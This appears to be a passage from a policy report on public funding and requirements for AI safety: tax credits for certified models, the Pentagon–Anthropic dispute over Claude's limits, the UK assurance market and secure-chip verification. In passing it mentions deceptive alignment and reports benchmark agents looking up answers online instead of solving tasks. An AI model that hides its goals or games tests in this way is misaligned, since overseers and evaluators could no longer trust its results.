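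He also proposes a tax credit for businesses and individuals who pay for certified AI services, with an illustrative rate of 10% per token. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Suppose an uncertified model costs $5.00 per million tokens and a certified one costs $5.40. (Both prices are invented.) With the credit, the certified model costs

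$5.40 × 0.9 = $4.86

and a buyer who thinks the two are equally useful will switch to it. At $5.60 the certified model would cost $5.04 after the credit, and the buyer would stay with the other. As in the bidding example, a 10% credit can offset a safety cost of up to about 11% of the price. It would do nothing for people who use free chatbots.

Tokens are as easy to count as kilowatt-hours, but deciding which ones deserve the credit is harder. Arbel suggests certifying a model's resistance to hostile inputs, its safeguards against misuse, how far people can interpret its reasoning, and its resistance to "deceptive alignment," meaning good behavior that hides different goals. Testers can already assess the first two, though imperfectly, but no one has a reliable test for deceptive alignment. Arbel accepts that the criteria would start with common-sense requirements, and would update them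 once or twice a year. Choosing who would certify the models is a separate problem.

The credit could also become expensive without changing much. If all the leading models qualified, the government would pay 10% of what businesses already spend on them. This would also make AI cheaper overall, so people would use more of it. A credit that only the safest models could earn would avoid much of this waste, but more developers would lobby to loosen the criteria.

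### Would the credit reach foreign developers?

Arbel argues that a credit for users could influence developers outside American jurisdiction. He says tax advantages for efficient products led Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar manufacturers to redesign what they sold, because they wanted American customers.

Access to a large market can have this effect, but the appliance example gives little support to a voluntary credit. The United States has had mandatory efficiency standards for many appliances since the late 1980s, and a manufacturer can't legally sell a refrigerator there that fails them, even if it was built abroad. Arbel doesn't separate the effect of these rules from that of tax credits. The main federal credit for efficient refrigerators and washing machines, which Congress created in 2005, went to manufacturers for machines they produced in the United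 States, so a Korean company couldn't claim it for machines made in Korea.

A foreign AI developer could offer a certified version of its model to Americans and a less restricted one elsewhere more easily than an appliance maker could run two production lines. But once a developer has paid for a safety technique, using it everywhere may cost little.

The credit would have the least influence on developers that publish their models' weights. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers without paying the developer, so the credit would bring the developer no extra revenue. An American firm that sells access to the model might still seek certification.

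If Congress created a credit for safe AI, it might well exclude the foreign developers Arbel hopes to influence, which would narrow the credit's reach further. The purchasing memorandum and GSA's clause both favor American AI, and Congress tightened the limits on foreign ties when it revised the IRA's credits.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

A large customer can also press a developer to remove restrictions. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, under terms that became looser than those for ordinary customers. The terms still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically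 or see how the military used the model.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

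Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that day that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind such designations to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems.

The government's main concern was that a supplier might interfere with a lawful military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, however, the company's chief executive told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. In a memorandum,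 Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during fighting, and that officials could not inspect the model for hidden biases.

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and described a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth also objected in principle to a private company having a veto over military decisions.

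### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

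Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

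On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the case under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges in the majority had suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be reason enough for the label.

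The rulings concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the second lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Anthropic won the first. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He notes that in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

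Reasonable people can disagree about whether the two limits were safety features. The ban on mass surveillance concerned what a customer may do with a working product, and elected officials have a strong claim to decide that. Anthropic's doubt about autonomous weapons was partly a judgment that the product wasn't good enough for the job, and a buyer would normally want a supplier to give that kind of warning.

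In either case, the episode is a problem for the AI Safety Charter. In the same year, GSA wrote a clause requiring vendors to report weakened safeguards, and the Pentagon excluded a vendor after the vendor refused to relax its limits. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A developer deciding whether to invest in stricter limits has to consider that a later administration might buy elsewhere because of them.

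Anthropic kept the limits despite the pressure, at least through the court rulings. But the pressure created an opening for competitors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. The government's need for good models also limited how much it would pressure Anthropic. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that could help defend computer systems.

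### How much leverage does the government have?

Direct federal purchases are small compared with what leading developers earn from private customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. By August, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $5 billion, so the agreement could have supplied about 2% of it, and the company has grown quickly since. The Pentagon signed agreements with the same maximum value with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Total federal spending on AI is harder to estimate because agencies also buy AI as part of cloud services and other software.

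In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1. A 10% price preference has little effect at that price. The developers probably wanted the users and the prestige more than the money, so a government could gain more influence by controlling who may offer such a deal than by adjusting prices.

The government has more influence when that influence extends to its contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the yearly maximum under its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers raised concerns with the company, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

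The government could take the same route with safety by requiring that the AI federal contractors use in their own offices meet a minimum standard. The standard would then cover a much larger market than the government's own purchases. GSA's final clause, however, generally exempts AI that contractors use only internally. Extending the clause to internal use would raise costs for many companies with no role in developing AI. It would also need clear legal authority. Judge Lin found that Hegseth lacked such authority when he tried to control contractors' unrelated business.

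## The United Kingdom's attempt to build an AI assurance industry

A safety standard in a government contract is only useful if someone can check which products meet it. Assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on claims about them. Since at least 2021 the UK government has tried to build an industry that does this work. It hopes the industry will make British companies more willing to use AI and will sell its services abroad.

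### What assurance firms sell

Some assurance firms provide consultants who train a company's staff, help it decide which AI risks to look for and set up procedures for dealing with them. Others sell software that tests AI systems. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications might pay one firm to write its rules for approving new models, and another to test whether the current model rejects equally qualified groups of applicants at different rates.

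*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that specialist AI assurance firms' main customers include financial companies, life-science companies and drugmakers. These industries were already used to paying for audits and safety tests. Most customers wanted to protect their reputations.

Few of these customers are likely to be frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for security risks at public expense, while assurance firms mostly deal with the much larger number of AI systems that ordinary companies build or buy. A stronger assurance industry could therefore prevent many everyday failures but do little about the most powerful models.

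### 524 firms, or 84

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,572 people in this work and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it.

Only 84 of the 524 firms were specialists. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified companies, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The specialists contributed £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the £1.01 billion total. AI developers, the largest group, make the kind of product that needs checking, so the total is a poor guide to how much independent checking takes place. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that independent firms are a relatively small part of the market. It also gives two totals, 524 firms in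 the foreword and 161 in the introduction, without explaining the difference.

A 2023 government study had found 17 specialists. Some of the increase to 84 may reflect a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector.

There are two forecasts for 2035. The consultancy that sized the market for DSIT explains the lower one in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. If the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, it could reach £6.53 billion, even if many of its present problems persist. The roadmap's figure is £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed," and the roadmap gives no method for it. The annual growth each forecast requires is

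(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18%

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30%

The higher forecast depends on the use of AI, not the quality of assurance. Assurance grows when companies use more AI, because there is then more to check, whereas solar power grew by taking customers from coal. A tenfold increase in assurance might mean that companies check their systems more carefully, or only that they have ten times as many systems.

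### The 2025 roadmap

The government published its roadmap in September 2025. One problem it describes is that customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. It cites a World Privacy Forum report finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. The government considered three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What it would tell a customer | Main difficulty |
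|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | The auditor has the right skills | Few suitable courses and qualifications exist |
| Certify assurance processes | The firm carries out a bias audit, for example, in an approved way | Experts have not settled on best practice, and certification is slow and expensive |
| Accredit assurance firms | The firm is competent and impartial | Few standards exist to judge firms against |

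The United Kingdom chose to start by certifying individuals, and suggested auditors as the first group. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure computer products, was a discouraging precedent for certifying processes because approval took an average of six months to a year. Developers could well replace an AI model in that time.

The roadmap leaves the certification of AI products out of its scope, and none of the three options provides it. A tax credit for certified AI, like the one Arbel proposes, would need product certification.

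Auditors also need an unusual mix of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that they must understand an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The roadmap proposes a skills framework that lists what people in different assurance jobs need to know. Colleges and professional bodies could base courses and certificates on it.

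Assurance firms often struggle to get information from the companies that hire them. An audit of management procedures may need only documents, while a full technical audit may need the training data and access to the model's inner workings. Clients worry about trade secrets, and some hand over more than the auditor needs, which creates security and privacy risks. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an auditor can test a model without being able to copy it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted one. But the roadmap gives auditors no right to companies' information and commits the government only to mapping what auditors need, writing guidelines and later looking for ways to put them into practice.

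Finally, the government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of checking highly capable AI.

Frontier Economics had suggested five types of policy: raising awareness, giving companies incentives to use assurance, accrediting products and professionals, funding research, and creating consortiums. DSIT had already started raising awareness in 2024. The roadmap included the last three types but no new incentives for companies to buy assurance.

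### What the government had delivered by late 2026

The consortium that is supposed to carry out much of the roadmap started work in June 2026, nine months after the government announced it. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members include the national accreditation and standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium has an initial one-year term to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up the skills framework and map the information that auditors need. A certification scheme would come later.

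Nearly all of the innovation fund appears to have gone to NPL, the government-owned laboratory responsible for the UK's measurement standards. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows a £10.5 million award before tax to set up and run a research center from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT held no competition, citing "technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the center as part of the £11 million fund. If the fund covers the whole contract, £500,000 is left for other recipients. According to the roadmap, a first round would open for applications in spring 2026, but none seems to have opened.

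There is a good case for spending the money this way, because no single firm has much reason to work out how certain a test result is when every competitor can use the answer. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a test may show how a system performed on one set of data, but a buyer also needs to know how far the result applies to their own data, staff and procedures. Measurement laboratories already answer similar questions about thermometers and scales. The contract also requires the center to help companies develop and validate assurance products.

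The center is still at an early stage. In September, NPL asked the public for evidence, due by October 9, to help it decide which testing problems to work on first. It scheduled the official launch for November 10.

*Assuring growth* (2024), from the think tank Social Market Foundation, had proposed a larger program with mandatory standards, seed funding, and £50 million in prizes and milestone payments. Prizes pay only for tools that work, but someone first has to define what counts as working, and NPL's research might help with that.

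In June 2026 the government also announced a £100 million expansion of Bridge AI, a program that helps businesses adopt AI. The expansion includes support with assurance. The roadmap's future is less certain. By November the government's website had labeled it a paper of the 2024–2026 Starmer government, so its later steps depend on different ministers.

### Could evaluation become cheap, like solar power?

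Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's co-founder and chief executive, offers a theory of how such an industry could take off. In his essay for Transluce comparing cheap evaluation to cheap solar power, he argues that technology changes what governments and companies can do in two main ways. It makes a problem measurable, as infrared imaging did for methane leaks, and it lowers the cost of the solution, as happened with solar panels.

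Evaluating an AI agent is still expensive. Steinhardt writes that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. It pays people to do the same tasks for comparison, runs the agent many times, and reads the records to find out why the agent succeeded or failed. He expects that if evaluations became cheap enough, developers' curiosity, customers' demands and the fear of lawsuits would make them routine. Transluce's tool Docent helps with reading the records, and he reports that its costs have fallen and its quality has risen as more people have used it. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in the tool's success.

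Other evidence suggests that some parts of an evaluation are already cheap. In 2025, a team led by researchers at Princeton ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The team also used a language model to search the records of these runs, and found agents looking up a benchmark online instead of solving the task. A person would have needed far longer to find this by reading thousands of records.

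However, newer models can cost more to test even if the price of a given amount of text falls, because they may produce more text during a test. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o.

The cost of human comparisons is harder to reduce. METR collected 563 human attempts at one set of 189 tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is over $150,000. Testing more capable models also requires longer tasks. Steinhardt cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a tester who needs eight-hour tasks today would need 64-hour tasks in 21 months, and the cost of one human attempt would rise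 from $800 to $6,400.

A subsidy could still help by paying for tests that many companies share. Suppose a set of tests costs $500,000 to develop and $5,000 to run on each model. (These figures are invented.) A single customer would have to pay $505,000, but with 50 customers the cost is

$500,000 ÷ 50 + $5,000 = $15,000 each

This differs from solar's experience curve because the tests stop being useful once models can pass all of them or have been trained on the answers. Someone then has to develop a new set. A government would have to keep paying, though it might pay less each time if better tools reduced the development cost.

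### Who would buy it?

A lower price creates customers only if companies want the product. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit costs £30,000 and a company expects it to prevent £10,000 in losses. With a 50% subsidy, the company would still have to pay £15,000, so it wouldn't buy the audit. But if a large customer whose business was worth £50,000 in profit refused to deal with unaudited suppliers, the company would pay the full price.

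British companies seem closer to the first situation. DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders found that 98% had heard of risk assessments but only 35% had heard of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Customers knew little about the risks or how assurance could reduce them. The public also worried about a limited range of harms, so their buying decisions gave companies little guidance. In defense and security, where mistakes can have serious consequences, techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) still describes both supply and demand as limited.

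The industry expected legislation to help. In 2024 the government said it intended to introduce binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful AI, and early in 2025 an expert interviewed by the accountants' institute ICAEW thought a law might emerge late that year. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) still described growing calls for regulation. Some British customers were instead buying assurance because of foreign laws, including the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software.

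New York City's experience shows that a law requiring audits may not create much demand for them. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking it.

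The Ada Lovelace Institute wants policymakers to support demand directly, for instance by subsidizing companies that use certification schemes, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. A subsidy would bring in companies for which an audit is almost worth the price. Companies with something to hide would still avoid audits, but government purchasing rules or a legal requirement would be more likely to reach them.

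### When companies pay their own auditors

An auditor who fails a client may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For these plants:

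- The experiment assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The economists reported in 2013 that auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

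AI companies could likewise pay into a fund that assigns auditors at random and repeats some of their tests. Catching a lenient auditor would be harder, though, because two AI auditors may honestly choose different tests and reach different conclusions, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Whoever repeated the tests would also need the same access to the model as the original auditor. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified firms, which may not yet exist for frontier models.

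Selling advice creates a second conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. The UK's count of the assurance industry includes both advisers and testers, and some firms may want to do both for the same client. The consortium's code of ethics could discourage this, but it will be voluntary.

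The stakes are highest for frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Those companies have an interest in who assesses them, and evaluators can easily come to depend on the companies they assess, as METR's reliance on free credits from OpenAI shows.

### Licensing the verifiers

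Under some American proposals, the government would license private verifiers. In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets," the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that the government specify the results it wants and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any that failed to achieve the results.

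This creates customers by law. It only partly solves the problem of lenient auditors, because companies could still choose the most lenient private regulator. The threat of losing a license works best when failures are common enough to reveal which regulator is careless, but a regulator that overlooked a small chance of catastrophe could keep a perfect record for years.

California's Senate Bill 813 took a voluntary approach. It proposed exempting developers from lawsuits for harm if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models, according to *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, a blog post from Armilla, which sells AI insurance. The exemption could be a powerful incentive. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost it a hypothetical $50 million a year, an exemption would be worth far more than the price of almost any audit. But people harmed by a model that a panel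 had wrongly approved could not sue the developer, and the developer would have less reason to fix problems the panel had missed. Armilla thinks it is reasonable to doubt such a broad exemption while evaluation methods are still immature.

### What insurers could add

An insurer loses money when a client's AI causes harm, so it has a reason to prefer strict auditors. Armilla describes a "virtuous circle" in which companies get an independent assessment and insurers reward them with lower premiums. If a company pays £200,000 a year for insurance and an audit costs £30,000, a 20% discount would save it £40,000 and cover the audit, but a 10% discount would save it only £20,000.

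techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that insurers are already taking assurance into account when they decide what to cover, and that investors are asking for it before they put money into companies. techUK is a trade association that represents assurance firms among others, and the article gives no figures for how often this happens.

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which defects were dangerous. Insurers can learn about chatbots that give customers wrong information in much the same way, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, so an insurer that has promised to pay at most £10 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes £20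 million or £20 billion in damage.

Insurers can also decline to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Companies that lose this coverage may go uninsured, or they may turn to specialists such as Armilla, which could ask for an assessment first.

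Liability insurance and Senate Bill 813's exemption would work against each other. Companies buy liability insurance because people can sue them, so a developer with an exemption would need less of it. Insurers would then lose less money if the panel did its job badly.

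## Secure-chip programs

Auditors usually can't check an AI developer's claims without seeing things the developer wants to keep secret. Secure chips, which are AI chips with built-in ways to prove facts about their location or use, could supply some of the evidence without exposing other information the developer wants to keep secret. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, the current and former directors of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, want public money to pay for research on these chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead require companies to secure the chips they export.

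### What a chip could prove, and to whom

The basic method is a digital signature. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and records a matching public key. To check a chip's identity, a server sends it a random number. The chip uses its private key to sign the number, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The random number is different every time, so nobody can reuse an old signature.

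A chip can sign other statements in the same way, such as how many calculations it did last week. Ammann and Dalrymple's proposal, published by the think tank IFP, describes several uses:

| What the chip could prove | Who might want the proof |
|---|---|
| It is in an approved country | Officials who enforce export controls |
| A model passed a certain safety test | Customers and regulators |
| A developer used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model | Regulators, or other governments under a treaty |
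| Nobody altered the work a customer sent to a data center | The customer |

Today's AI market has been compared to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers worried that a car was more worn out than the seller admitted, and the odometer let honest sellers prove how far the car had been driven. The comparison also suggests two limits of secure chips. A chip could prove that a model passed a test but not that the test was any good, just as an odometer doesn't show whether the brakes work. Chips might also be tampered with, as odometers were when dishonest sellers learned to wind them back.

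### Measuring distance by delay

Location is the easiest of these facts to check. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

Mainland China is well over 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. A smuggler can delay a reply, making the chip appear farther away than it is, but can't speed it up to make the chip appear closer.

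A slow reply proves much less. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If a chip is 800 kilometers away, the cable is 1,200 kilometers long and the computing takes 3 milliseconds, the reply takes

2 × 1,200 ÷ 200 + 3 = 15 milliseconds

and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A server closer to the chip would give a better answer. Near a border, it would have to be very close. Guangzhou is about 800 kilometers from Hanoi, so a chip that answers a Hanoi server in 10 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China. Ruling out China would take a reply within about one millisecond.

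Even a fast reply shows only that the private key is nearby. If someone extracts the key from the chip, another computer can answer for the chip. The check also doesn't identify the chip's users. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip in the building would pass. The check doesn't show whether users are designing a drug or training a dangerous model, either.

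A chip that stops responding might have been smuggled, broken or unplugged, and an official would have to find out which. The check is therefore most useful for helping investigators decide where to look.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has a tool that works partly this way. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia sells millions of data-center chips a year.

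### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design would also check what a chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne's *Part II* (2025), the technical volume of a three-part report that ARIA commissioned, calls it "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," or flexHEG. The design pairs an AI chip with a guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against a set of rules, and puts both in a secure enclosure that protects them from tampering.

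Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. (The figures in this example are invented.) A developer has 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. In a day they do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

calculations, so they would reach the limit in about 29 days. No chip could detect this alone, because each does only a hundred-thousandth of the work. The guarantee processors would have to exchange signed counts and add them up. They could then report whether the total was within the limit without revealing the model or the data, and if the agreement allowed it, they could stop the chips before they went over.

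In the strongest version of the design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It lets the processor check the work without relying on the rest of the chip, whose design is usually a trade secret.

If governments only want to verify what happened in the past, the enclosure needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open thousands of chips without an inspector noticing. Enforcing a promise about the future requires a stronger enclosure, because a government could sign the agreement and later remove the guarantee processors. The enclosure would have to detect the attempt and permanently disable the chip.

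Changing the rules would require approval from parties named in advance, such as both governments in the example. The design would be public so that each side could check it for backdoors the other might have planted.

### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. Their own estimates suggest that chips with the components built in would come later. It might take one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. After that, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for training frontier models. The total is therefore

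1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the low end

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the high end

The estimated timeline starts when a manufacturer begins serious work. If one had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2028 and early 2033. The estimate assumes companies keep adding chips at the recent pace. If they slow down, old chips will stay useful for longer.

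Adding components to existing chips would be faster. An outside company could replace a server's network card with one that also serves as a guarantee processor, and might not need much help from the chipmaker. But an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip. New firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, could be ready even sooner, but it would depend on existing chips' security features, which don't stop every physical attack.

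The report proposes separate research projects on the remaining technical problems with the enclosure, the guarantee processor, accurate recording of the chip's calculations and automated checking of that record. The last two are difficult because the processor has to determine from multiplications and data transfers whether a developer is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Some of the design goals also conflict. A guarantee processor spread throughout the chip would be harder to disable but harder for outsiders to audit. The enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting heat escape and, ideally, allowing repairs. It also has to avoid false alarms. If one chip in a thousand wrongly disabled itself each year, a data center with 100,000 chips costing $30,000 each would lose $3 million worth of working equipment annually.

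### Paying for a prototype

Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public research program costing around $30 million. A DARPA-style agency could fund competing teams, or a new nonprofit could bring all the specialists together in one organization. The program would aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and the chip industry would then turn it into a product. They think the usual scattered academic grants would be too slow.

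The proposal argues that secure-chip technology would pay off commercially as well as make AI safer. Developers could protect their models' weights from theft and prove to cautious customers that a model has the safeguards they claim. Data centers could show that nobody had sabotaged a customer's work. American companies could sell chips more widely abroad because the chips would enforce limits on their own use. The proposal doesn't estimate how much any of this would be worth.

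Ammann and Dalrymple argue that customer demand won't be enough to get this research funded, because no company has the necessary mix of skills, resources and incentives, and the market would move too slowly for the next wave of data centers. Their argument is plausible for an open design that every competitor could copy, for the same reason that developers underinvest in safety techniques. It is less convincing for features that one chipmaker can develop and sell. Nvidia already offers "confidential computing," which protects data and models while a chip is working on them, and it built Fleet Intelligence without a research subsidy. Public money would add most by funding the parts that let rival companies or governments trust one another's chips, since few customers pay for that today.

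A prototype also wouldn't put secure chips in data centers. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, or about 5% if regulations required it. For a $10 billion data center, 1–2% is $100 million to $200 million, several times the cost of the whole research program. If the commercial benefits were small, a government would have to cover that cost or require companies to pay it.

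### The Chip Security Act

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. The bill would require security mechanisms but would not subsidize them. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government's own work under the bill would cost about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is less than half the cost of the proposed research program.

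The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the chip security bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that members of both parties backed it. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism." The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would decide which mechanisms count. The options include signals that reveal a chip's location, inspections of data centers, and written statements from companies.

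The act might therefore never require the kind of location check described above. Earlier drafts were stricter on this point. The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, published by the House Rules Committee, called for mechanisms that "implement location verification."

The deadlines also lengthened. The table draws on *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants a tougher law and has no legal training.

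| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule requiring companies to report possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of suitable stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |

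If the act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2030, if ever. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. She also objects that the text provides only for "periodic" inspections. A company that knows the date of a visit can hide evidence beforehand, so nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

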